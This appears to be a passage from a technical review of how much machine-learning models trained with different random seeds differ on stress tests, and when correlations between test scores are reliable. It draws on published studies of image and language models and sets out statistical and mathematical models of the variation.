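*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reaches a similar result with a different method. D'Amour and colleagues compared the variation in accuracy across seeds with the variation expected if errors fell at random among the models. On standard ImageNet images, the observed variation was consistent with chance (p = 0.203 for ResNet-50 and 0.474 for BiT). On ObjectNet, it was clearly larger than chance would produce (p = 0.002 and below 0.001).

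They also found one notable correlation, between ordinary accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy. It was 0.47 for the 30 BiT models (95% interval 0.13 to 0.71) and 0.22 for the 50 ResNet-50s, with an interval that includes zero. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.47 implies that the ordinary test has a reliability of at least 0.47², or 0.22. The BiT runs used different starting-weight distributions, which may have created some real differences in quality.

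### Noise cannot explain the results for pixelation and contrast

For the corrupted photographs, the noise variance is at most p(1 − p)/n, where p is the average accuracy and n is the number of images. This binomial formula would be exact if every image were equally hard. Real tests contain many images that nearly every seed gets right or nearly every seed gets wrong, and these add little noise. On CIFAR-10 the formula overstates the variance by a factor of about 2.5, so it exaggerates how much noise could weaken the correlation.

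For ResNet-50 on pixelated images, the noise has a standard deviation of at most √(0.197 × 0.803/50,000), or 0.18 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was 2.4 points, so noise accounts for at most 0.6% of the variance. The table shows the same calculation for the other corruptions, based on the means and standard deviations that D'Amour and colleagues published.

| Corruption | ResNet-50, observed standard deviation | ResNet-50, maximum noise | ResNet-50, minimum reliability | BiT, minimum reliability |
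|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 2.4 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Contrast | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Motion blur | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Brightness | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0 |

Noise can reduce the correlation between pixelation and contrast scores by only about 2% for ResNet-50, so if real ability on the two corruptions were strongly correlated, the scores would be too. All the corruptions are applied to the same 50,000 photographs, so any noise they share would most likely raise the correlations between them and can't explain why they are low.

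The effect of noise is less certain for brightness. The published standard deviation of 0.3 is rounded, so the minimum reliability for ResNet-50 could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.61. If the standard deviation is exactly 0.3, the minimum reliability is 0.47, and noise could shrink a correlation between brightness and pixelation by about a third. For BiT, the maximum noise is as large as the whole observed spread on brightness, so the formula gives no useful limit.

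A weak correlation between pixelation and contrast scores is good evidence that seeds differ in which shifts they handle well. If ordinary accuracy correlates weakly with a stress test, that shows only that ordinary accuracy is no use for choosing among these seeds.

Dividing the observed correlation by √(R_A × R_B) to recover the true one works badly when reliability is low. Li and Ni tried it on two measures of how hard each training image is, where the noise came from retraining. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation had an absolute value above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. They prove that the correction has infinite expected squared error even if the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate seeds, because an estimated reliability can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

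Their alternative is to correct the correlation only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper ends of the reliabilities' confidence intervals. In simulations with 500 units, this cut the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. The rule leaves the correlation uncorrected where reliability is in doubt, as it is for ordinary ImageNet accuracy in D'Amour and colleagues' ensembles.

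### How many models a correlation needs

More test images reduce sampling noise, but they don't remove the uncertainty from having few models. The table gives the 95% interval when the observed correlation is zero, and the smallest true correlation that an experiment would detect at least 80% of the time. Both columns are for Pearson's coefficient and independently trained models.

| Number of models | 95% interval around zero | Smallest correlation detected 80% of the time | Example |
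|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.63 | 0.79 | Retinal and skin models |
| 30 | ±0.36 | 0.49 | BiT |
| 50 | ±0.28 | 0.39 | ResNet-50 |
| 100 | ±0.20 | 0.28 | BERT fine-tuned on MNLI |
| 1,000 | ±0.06 | 0.09 | ResNet-18 |

These intervals are for the correlation between observed scores. Dividing them by √(R_A × R_B) gives the wider intervals for the correlation between real abilities. With 50 models, the interval for pixelation and contrast, which are both reliable tests, is still about ±0.28. The ImageNet validation set and ImageNet-V2 are much noisier, and their interval is roughly ±0.8 even with 1,000 models.

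### Certified robustness on digits and on Mars

Both sources of uncertainty affect the split-half results in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, by Minh Le and Phuong Cao. They trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in images of the Martian surface. For each network, they counted how many of 100 test images it was certifiably robust on. They then correlated the counts for the first 50 images with those for the other 50.

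The correlations of 0.96 for digits and 0.46 for Mars come from the paper's discussion of related work. The results section has a separate correlation for each size of change. The three for digits range from 0.966 to 0.989, and the six for Mars range from 0.311 to 0.834.

With ten networks, the correlation of 0.311 has a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.79. The six Mars correlations come from the same ten networks, so they aren't independent. The lowest digit correlation, 0.966, has an interval from 0.86 to 0.99.

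Sampling noise could also account for much of the difference between the datasets. With 100 images, binomial sampling noise has a standard deviation of at most about 5 percentage points. The standard deviation across seeds was far above that on digits, at 20.5 to 28.9 points, but only 4.9 to 6.3 points on Mars for five of the six sizes of change. For the sixth, it was 11.8 points, and the correlation was 0.733, the second highest of the six. A split-half correlation is expected to be weak when the real spread is small and each half has only 50 images.

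If so, more images would help identify the better Mars networks. Li and Ni give the standard formula for the reliability of a test K times as long, the Spearman–Brown formula:

R_K = K·R₁ / (1 + (K − 1)·R₁).

A split-half correlation of 0.311 is an estimate of the reliability of a 50-image test. A 1,000-image test is 20 times as long (K = 20), so its predicted reliability is 0.90. Le and Cao doubt that adding test data would address the variance. More data would not make the networks more alike, but it could show which ones are more robust.

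### Do templates create false differences between models?

Language tests are a harder case, because researchers often generate them from templates. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained several language models with ten seeds each and evaluated them on standard and stress tests of natural language inference. For BERT-base, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.24 points on MNLI, 1.51 on HANS and 3.76 on a test of numerical reasoning. For RoBERTa-large, it was 5.25 on the numerical test, which is 27 times the MNLI figure after adjusting for test size.

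Scores on the synthetic part of EQUATE, a collection of tests on quantities, also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 points for BERT. But this part probably consists mostly of the same sentences as the numerical test above, since it includes examples from a numerical stress test and has a similar size and average score. The result is therefore probably not independent confirmation.

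Zhou and colleagues divided the variance in accuracy into two parts. If Cᵢ is 1 when a model answers example i correctly and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of examples,

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ).

The first term is the variation on single examples, and the second is the tendency of models to get different examples right or wrong together. The table gives the square roots of both terms for BERT, in percentage points, and the covariance's share of the total variance.

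| Test | Examples | Total | Single examples | Covariance | Share from covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (standard) | 9,842 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 | below 0 |
| MNLI (standard) | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| EQUATE, natural text | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.2 |
| Antonyms | 1,561 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Word overlap | 9,815 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 | 0.99 |
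| Numerical reasoning | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 | 0.99 |

The published covariances are absolute values. For SNLI, the total variance is smaller than the single-example part, so the covariance must be negative. All the shares are rough estimates because they come from only ten seeds.

This covariance term equals Jordan's estimate of real variance, apart from the factor n/(n − 1), so the last column estimates reliability. But Jordan treats covariance as evidence of real differences between models, while Zhou and colleagues attribute it mainly to tests whose examples are too similar.

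HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs built from only 30 templates. Zhou and colleagues argue that if a model changes its answer on one sentence from a template, it will probably change its answer on hundreds of others, and the total score will jump. When they plotted the correlations between predictions on individual HANS examples, they found clear blocks that matched the templates. Tests from natural text had much less covariance. On this view, 1,000 sentences from one template are closer to one test question than to 1,000 independent ones.

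Their best-known example is weaker evidence. It is two HANS pairs with a covariance of 0.278, the maximum possible with ten seeds, which means that five models got both pairs right and the other five got both wrong. HANS has about 450 million combinations of two pairs, so many unrelated ones would reach this maximum by chance, a problem the block pattern doesn't have.

There is also evidence that the differences between seeds are real. Zhou and colleagues used part of each stress test to choose the checkpoint and found that seeds still differed, and they accept that different seeds lead to models with different performance. McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that some of these differences extend beyond a single sentence pattern. Across their 100 BERT copies, accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, an average over five patterns, had a standard deviation of 12 points. If the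 patterns varied independently, a typical pattern would need a standard deviation of about 27 points to produce this. The subject–object pattern ranged from 0% to 66%, which suggests a standard deviation of only about 13 points, so the patterns must largely rise and fall together. Some copies could be better at grammar, or they could just be more ready to answer "non-entailment".

The disagreement is about which new examples a score should predict performance on. A model that does well on one template will do well on new sentences from that template, so the difference between models is real in Jordan's sense. But Jordan's estimator can't show whether the model will also do well on new templates that test the same skill, unless the templates themselves are a large random sample.

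*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a finer division of variance for software agents that explore maps, and it carries over to templates. With T templates and m sentences for each, the variance between seeds is

σ²_seed + σ²_seed×template / T + σ²_noise / (T·m).

The first term is a general difference between seeds, the second is each seed's particular strengths on particular templates, and the third is noise on single sentences. HANS has m = 1,000, so its noise term is tiny. Only more templates, not more sentences, can reduce the second term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also warns that adding up the variance on each question works for the randomness in a model's sampled answers, but not for training seeds, which can affect many questions at once.

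For the BERT models, sentence-level noise can't explain why HANS correlates so weakly with the other stress tests, but a narrow choice of templates might. Two tests of the same general skill can correlate weakly if most of the variation in each comes from a few templates. For someone who wants to know how a model handles those exact constructions, the low correlations need no correction for the choice of templates. For someone interested in grammar as a whole, the relevant measure of reliability is the correlation across seeds between scores on one half of the HANS templates and scores on the other half. The published weights of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models are enough to calculate it.

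## Sets of models that differ in more than the seed

The mostly weak correlations between stress-test scores across seeds seem to conflict with a well-established result. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy under many distribution shifts rises with in-distribution accuracy across models that differ in architecture, size and amount of training data. If in-distribution accuracy largely determines a model's score on each shifted test, scores on any two shifted tests should also rise together.

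The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of model sets. Miller and colleagues compared poor models with good ones, and a good model tends to do better on every test. The models in a seed ensemble are almost equally good, so their scores differ mainly because each model has strengths on particular tests.

### The trend across models

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on the original data against its accuracy on shifted data and fitted a straight line after applying the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, to both accuracies. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. The transform turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, which stretches the differences between very accurate models. In the table, R² is the share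 of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection procedure | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, images of the same classes taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
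| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the number of training images moved a CIFAR-10 model along the line that relates accuracy on CIFAR-10 to accuracy on CIFAR-10.2.

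Correlations this strong leave little room for two shifted tests to disagree. If scores on tests A and B correlate with in-distribution accuracy at r_A and r_B, the correlation between A and B is at least

r_A·r_B − √((1 − r_A²)(1 − r_B²)).

For models scored on all three sets, this gives about 0.99 for CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10. Miller and colleagues conclude that where the trend holds, one can choose a model for shifted data by picking the one with the best in-distribution accuracy. This works well for choosing between architectures but helps little with ImageNet seeds, whose in-distribution scores differ mostly by noise.

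### General quality and test-specific ability

A common-factor model shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model's scores on tests A and B are

A = q + u_A and B = q + u_B,

where q is the model's general quality, which helps equally on both tests, and u_A and u_B are strengths that matter on one test only. If the three quantities are unrelated, and the test-specific parts both have standard deviation σ_u, the correlation between the scores is

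r = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_u²).

The table sets the test-specific spread σ_u to 1 and varies the spread in quality.

| Spread in quality (σ_q) | Correlation between the two tests |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 |

The tests and the test-specific abilities are the same in every row, and only the choice of models changes. Similarly, reading and arithmetic scores correlate strongly among pupils aged 6 to 16, because older pupils are better at both, but less strongly within a single class. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

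Jordan's thousand ResNet-18 networks allow a rough check. Suppose their spread in general quality equals their noise-corrected spread on the ImageNet validation set, 0.034 percentage points, and each point of quality adds one point to each shifted score. The corrected spreads on ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch are 0.179 and 0.257 points, so the expected correlation between the two scores is 0.034²/(0.179 × 0.257), or about 0.025. The observed correlation was about 0.03 in magnitude, too small to distinguish from zero. If the quality spread were 5 points and the test-specific spreads stayed the same, the expected correlation would be above 0.99. Test-specific abilities probably vary more between architectures than between seeds, so the actual correlation for a varied set of models would be somewhat lower.

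The same calculation predicts a correlation of only about 0.025 between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch scores, but the observed correlation was 0.37. The test-specific parts of these scores must therefore be related, which fits Jordan's explanation that the two sets overlap in content. Differences in general quality barely affect correlations across seeds, so these correlations are useful for finding such overlaps.

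Miller and colleagues' own theory leads to a similar division. They consider two classes of data points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. The shift multiplies the centres by α, moves them a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, the accuracies before and after the shift satisfy

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) · cos(θ, Δ).

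The first term on the right depends only on how good the classifier is on the original data, while the second depends on how closely its weights line up with the direction of the shift. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.003 in the 100,000 dimensions of Miller and colleagues' simulation. This is negligible compared with the difference in the first term between a poor classifier and a good one. But among classifiers with equal accuracy on the original data, only the second term differs, so shifts in unrelated directions would rank them in unrelated orders.

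### Benchmarks for language models

Correlations between language-model benchmarks also depend on which models are compared. *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, an analysis of 15 benchmarks by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. Epoch AI reads this as evidence of a common factor, but warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. It required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks, so some of the individual figures are rough.

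Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, found that two benchmarks often agree over a wide range of models but not over a few top-ranked ones. This is close to what the common-factor model predicts, because the top few models are nearly equal in quality.

Sha and Zhao (2026) report a more extreme case in *BenchScope*. On a public leaderboard that scores 4,576 language models on six benchmarks, a single component accounted for 75.6% of the variance. Scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, had a rank correlation of about 0.5, but in a curated subset of 188 models the correlation was −0.64.

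Restricting the range of quality cannot by itself produce a negative correlation, because the formula above never gives a negative value. Sha and Zhao attribute part of the contrast between the two sets to differences in model size, but the correlation in the subset remained at −0.63 after they controlled for size. They suggest that selection or styles of training may also contribute. Selection could produce a negative correlation because the subset over-represents well-known models. If a model can become well known by excelling at either kind of task, models that are poor at both will be missing. A seed ensemble avoids this problem as long as nobody discards runs because of their test scores.

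The correlation between another pair of benchmarks on the same leaderboard, BBH (reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions), hardly depended on the choice of models. It was 0.96 overall and between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subpopulations. None of these subpopulations consists of models that differ only in seed, so the correlation might still be lower among such models.

### Shifts where the trend weakens

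Some shifts break the trend even across a wide range of models, including Camelyon17 and the addition of random noise to CIFAR-10 images. For the noise, Miller and colleagues found an R² of only 0.44. Their theory suggests that this happens because ordinary images vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others, whereas the noise is equally strong in all directions. A classifier that relies on directions in which ordinary images barely vary will lose the most accuracy. Models with equal ordinary accuracy can differ in how much they rely on those directions, so ordinary accuracy no longer determines the shifted score.

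To test the explanation, the researchers generated noise with the same pattern of variation as the images themselves. The R² rose to 0.93.

They also noticed that many corruptions followed a straighter line on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but could not explain why. This makes the contrast with models that differ only in seed clearer, because D'Amour and colleagues also used ImageNet corruptions and found no reliable correlations among 50 copies of ResNet-50.

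The trend was much weaker in an earlier version of the wildlife dataset because of how the data were split. Wildlife cameras take pictures in bursts, and the earlier version put pictures from the same burst in both the training set and the in-distribution test. Pretrained models formed a nearly vertical column on the plot, with similarly high scores on that test and widely different scores on new cameras. The column probably arose because models could score well on the in-distribution test by recognising near-copies of training pictures. The later version split the pictures by date, and the trend was much clearer. Because such a column also looks like underspecification, one should check the in-distribution test for duplicates before attributing the column to the seed.

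Repetition within the shifted test can weaken the trend too. Miller and colleagues built test sets of 10,000 images of cats and aeroplanes by altering a small number of original photographs many times. The R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94 as they used more originals. The test sets were always the same size, so the repetition itself weakened the trend. The HANS templates raise the same problem.

### Subsets with the opposite trend

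Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a strong overall trend can hide parts of a test on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 varied models for each dataset, then used an optimisation method to search the shifted data for a subset of a given size on which accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with in-distribution accuracy.

In the clearest example, 1,800 models classified chest X-rays by whether they showed any abnormal finding. The correlation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 images from an unfamiliar hospital system, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them. The positive trend must therefore come from the remaining 16,000 images.

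A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, so the researchers chose the images with one group of models and calculated the correlation on another. The result also held when the two groups contained different architecture families, though the correlations changed in strength. Randomly chosen subsets of images kept the positive trend. The images that models most often misclassified gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result.

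The effect varies greatly between datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues looked for the largest subset of the shifted data with a correlation of about −0.3. This subset made up about half of the shifted data in a collection of online comments, but only 6% in PACS, where models must recognise objects in sketches after training on other kinds of picture.

The common-factor model can accommodate this if quality has a different weight on each test:

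A = λ_A·q + u_A and B = λ_B·q + u_B.

The weight λ is negative on a subset with the opposite trend. Two tests whose weights have opposite signs would tend to correlate negatively across varied models. But q hardly varies across seeds, so there the weights have little effect and the correlation depends on the test-specific parts. A developer therefore can't use a correlation measured across architectures to predict the correlation across seeds, or even its sign.

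### Removing quality by calculation

A seed ensemble holds quality nearly constant by design. With a more varied set of models, one can try to remove differences in quality afterwards by calculating a partial correlation. This involves predicting each test's scores from in-distribution accuracy, subtracting the predictions, and correlating what is left. For straight-line predictions, the result is

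r_AB·I = (r_AB − r_AI·r_BI) / √((1 − r_AI²)(1 − r_BI²)),

where I is in-distribution accuracy.

*CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that exposes image classifiers to gradually stronger changes, uses a partial correlation to examine the effect of model size. Larger models did better under the shifts, but they also had higher ordinary accuracy. With ordinary accuracy controlled for, the correlation between size and shifted accuracy in one family of vision transformers was −0.358. The larger models' advantage therefore came from their higher ordinary accuracy, with no sign of a further benefit from size.

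The method removes quality completely only if in-distribution accuracy measures quality perfectly. In the first row of the common-factor table, quality has a spread of 5, each test-specific part has a spread of 1, and the two tests correlate at 0.96. If in-distribution accuracy equals quality exactly, the partial correlation is 0. If in-distribution accuracy also has an unrelated part of its own with a spread of 1, the partial correlation is 0.49. The test-specific parts are unrelated in both cases, so the 0.49 comes from variation in quality that the correction did not remove.

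### Checkpoints from the same training run

Two experiments on natural language inference follow models during fine-tuning and correlate their scores over time. Zhou and colleagues saved T checkpoints from each run and tested every checkpoint on all their datasets. For each seed, they calculated the rank correlation over time between the scores on two datasets, and then averaged over the set S of seeds:

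Corr(i, j) = (1/|S|) Σₛ Spearman[ (aⁱ₁ₛ, …, aⁱ_Tₛ), (aʲ₁ₛ, …, aʲ_Tₛ) ],

where aⁱₜₛ is the accuracy on dataset i of checkpoint t from seed s. Correlations between standard datasets exceeded 0.95. Most of the others were low, especially those of MNLI and SNLI (an older collection based on image captions) with the word-overlap and numerical tests. On the numerical test, accuracy could change dramatically from one checkpoint to the next.

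The formula measures correlation over time within each run and then averages over seeds, so it does not compare one seed with another. If accuracy on two tests rose steadily throughout training in ten runs, every run would have a correlation of 1, and so would the average, even if the final scores of the ten models were unrelated. The high correlations for standard datasets may mean little more than that models improve on all of them as they learn the task. The low correlations show that progress on MNLI is a poor guide to progress on some stress tests, which matters when deciding when to stop training. The correlation matrix from the 100 BERT copies is more relevant to choosing between finished models.

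In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) removed in-distribution accuracy from the comparison and used larger models. They fine-tuned four sizes of OPT (2.7 to 30 billion weights) and three sizes of OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion) on only 32, 64 or 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI. They ran each configuration three times and tested checkpoints on seven other datasets. They dropped the "neutral" pairs, so guessing scores 50%.

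The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 MNLI examples, with the variation over the three runs.

| Test | What it contains | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (in-distribution) | Several kinds of speech and writing | 89.0 ± 5.9 | 87.4 ± 12.0 |
| SNLI | Image captions | 86.8 ± 14.2 | 81.8 ± 24.8 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 74.7 ± 3.2 | 53.7 ± 9.5 |
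| RTE | General entailment | 71.2 ± 3.2 | 69.2 ± 4.0 |
| HANS | Pairs on which shortcuts fail | 59.3 ± 6.2 | 61.5 ± 7.4 |
| ANLI | Pairs that people wrote to fool models | 53.0 ± 1.0 | 68.3 ± 5.4 |
| WNLI | Pronouns | 50.7 ± 1.1 | 68.2 ± 12.5 |
| PAWS | Misleading paraphrases | 48.6 ± 1.5 | 66.9 ± 2.6 |

OPT and OLMo2 have similar accuracy on MNLI, but OPT does far better on science questions and OLMo2 on the last three tests.

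For each test, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a flexible curve that predicts a checkpoint's score from its in-distribution accuracy, and then correlated the residuals for every pair of tests. They found no general pattern. The same two tests could have a positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and the correlations were not stronger in larger models. The researchers conclude that the relation between two tests depends on the model and the training data.

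This is at best suggestive evidence about seeds. Neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, so a hundred checkpoints from one run carry much less information than a hundred separately trained models. Two scores that drift slowly during training can also correlate strongly by chance, either positively or negatively. Unreliable estimates would therefore also produce correlations that change sign from model to model.

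OPT 30B is close to guessing on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, so these scores are weak evidence of ability. Most of what remains after the correction is probably noise or a changing tendency to answer "yes". Such a change can produce correlations of either sign, as it can among the HANS categories.

Three runs are also far too few to compare seeds directly. A correlation over three finished models has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. One bad run can also dominate the results. OLMo2's average of 81.8% on SNLI, with a standard deviation of 24.8 points, is possible only if one of the three runs scored close to 50%.

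Training a single model with more seeds would be feasible. Boglioni and colleagues used 5,500 GPU hours in total. If they ran every combination of model, dataset and number of examples three times, they did 126 runs averaging about 44 hours each, including repeated testing during training. A hundred runs of one mid-sized model would therefore take no more GPU time than the original experiment, and testing only the finished models would reduce the time further.

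## Mathematical models of seed differences, and what choosing by one test gains

Simple mathematical models show how random starting weights can give each copy its own strengths on particular stress tests, and when two tests will measure the same strengths. The same mathematics gives a formula for how much a developer gains by training many copies and keeping the one that scores best on a single test.

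### One free number in an epidemic forecast

The simplest example in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* is a standard epidemic model, not a neural network. In this model, β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The largest share of the population infected at any one time is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). All three settings of β and D in the worked figures below fit the same early outbreak.

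| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth rate per day | Peak share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 30% |

D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D to simulated early data by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the values slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The final values depended on the starting value of D, and the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

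The forecasts vary enormously between runs here, but peak and total infections can't be weakly correlated, because for a given early growth rate, a longer infectious period raises both. The fitted models therefore rank in the same order on both. More generally, if training leaves only one quantity free, and each test score always rises or always falls as that quantity increases, any two tests must rank the models in the same order or in exactly reversed order. The weak correlations between HANS and the other BERT tests therefore suggest that fine-tuning leaves several quantities free.

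### The angle between two tests

A model with several free directions is still simple enough to solve by hand. It is only an illustration, and real networks will follow it loosely at best. Suppose that training fixes the weights in some directions and leaves a random remainder z in the others, with a new z for each seed. The in-distribution test doesn't respond to z, so all copies score the same on it. Stress tests A and B do respond:

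score on A = constant + a·z, and score on B = constant + b·z,

where a·z means a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + a₃z₃ if there are three free directions. Each entry of a is the number of points by which the score on A changes when z moves one unit in that direction.

If the entries of z are independent and all have standard deviation σ, the seed spread on A is σ|a|, where |a| is the length of a. The correlation between the two tests is

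r = a·b / (|a| |b|),

which is the cosine of the angle between a and b. For example, take a = (3, 1, 0), b = (0, 1, 3) and a third test with c = (3, 1, 1).

| Pair of tests | Product of the two vectors | Product of their lengths | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | √10 × √10 = 10 | 0.10 |
| a and c | 10 | √10 × √11 ≈ 10.5 | 0.95 |
| b and c | 4 | √10 × √11 ≈ 10.5 | 0.38 |

Scores on tests A and B each depend mostly on a direction that does not affect the other, so a copy's score on one barely helps predict its score on the other. Scores on tests A and C depend on nearly the same mixture of directions.

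All three tests have almost the same seed spread, between 3.2σ and 3.3σ. In this model, a test's seed spread is proportional to the length of its vector, so making the vector a ten times longer would make the spread on A ten times wider. It would not change any correlation, because the correlation between two tests depends on the angle between their vectors.

The cosine rule fails when z varies more in some directions than in others. If vᵢ is the variance of z in direction i, the correlation becomes

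r = Σ vᵢaᵢbᵢ / √(Σ vᵢaᵢ² × Σ vᵢbᵢ²).

Tests A and B share only the second direction. If the standard deviation of z is three times as large in that direction as in the others, the correlation between the tests rises from 0.10 to 0.50, and if it is ten times as large, the correlation reaches 0.92. If the first direction has three times the standard deviation instead, the correlation falls to about 0.03. The correlation therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the tests, and the same two tests could correlate strongly for one architecture and weakly for another.

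There is some evidence that language models vary more in some ways than in others. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of BERT from one checkpoint to rate the similarity of sentences, then looked for patterns in how the copies' ratings differed from the average. One pattern accounted for 22% of the variation. Twenty copies can show at most 19 patterns, which would account for about 5% each if they were equally strong. Copies at one extreme of this pattern treated "man" and "nurse" as contradictory, while copies at the other extreme did not. Scores on two tests that both depended on gender stereotypes would probably correlate across these copies, even if the tests had little else in common.

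### Inputs outside the range of the training data

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove that a remainder of this kind exists in one simple case. They study logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight, adds up the results and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if negative. Training minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) over the training examples, where w is the list of weights and y is the correct label, 1 or −1.

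Suppose the training inputs don't vary in every possible direction. If every photograph shows a daytime scene, for instance, a feature that measures night-time lighting is always zero. Each step of gradient descent changes w by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so it can't change w in a direction that no training input contains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show that training ends at

ŵ = w* + P w₀,

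where w* depends only on the training data, w₀ is the starting weights, and P keeps only the part of w₀ that lies in directions absent from the data.

A new input splits in the same way into a familiar part x_in and an unfamiliar part x_out, so its total is w*·x_in + w₀·x_out. The first term is the same for every seed, and the second depends on the random starting weights. This matches the linear illustration, with P w₀ as the remainder z. Two shifts that introduce the same unfamiliar feature will change a copy's totals in related ways, while shifts that introduce perpendicular features will change them independently. Accuracy will follow this pattern only roughly, because it depends only on how many totals have the right sign.

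The theorem leads to a distinction between in-support and out-of-support shifts. A shift is in-support if every shifted input could reasonably have come from the training source. For example, suppose 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and the new data reverses these proportions. A model that relies on the background will do badly, but the training photographs already include some outdoor cats and indoor dogs, so in the simple mathematical model every seed does equally badly. A shift from day to night is out-of-support, and in that case the starting weights affect how well a model does.

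Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the idea by replacing random starting weights with pretrained ones. They measured how much more accurate a pretrained model was on shifted images than models trained from scratch that had the same accuracy on unshifted images. Pretraining gave almost no advantage when they changed how often each class appeared, or when they added a colour tint that matched the label only in training. It gave a substantial advantage when the shifted images were upside down or had a tint that never appeared in training.

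The contrast also appeared in existing test sets. Across 55 pretrained models, the largest advantage on ImageNet-V2 was 1.8 points, even though the biggest model had a billion weights and had trained on two billion captioned images. Some of the same models had a large advantage on ImageNet-Sketch. That advantage was much larger on pictures that didn't resemble ImageNet photographs than on pictures that did.

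This is good evidence that starting weights matter most outside the range of the training data. It is less direct evidence about seeds, because a pretrained network differs from a random one far more than two random ones differ from each other. Jordan's spreads on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2, which come from varying only the seed, also fit the theory.

Neural networks have many good solutions, and the order of the training examples can affect which one a run reaches. The theorem leaves this out. It implies that the order has no effect on the final weights, and that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint can differ only through their new final layers. Yet McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies, which all began from one checkpoint, varied widely on HANS. In logistic regression, every run reaches the same w*. When Jordan repeatedly trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, with a penalty on large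 weights that removes even the leftover part, the standard deviation was below 0.01 percentage points.

In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) look for a trained network's free directions numerically, using the curvature of the training loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. In low-curvature directions, the weights can move with little effect on the loss. If g is the gradient of the model's prediction on a test example with respect to the weights, the size of g's component in those directions estimates how much equally good models would disagree about that example.

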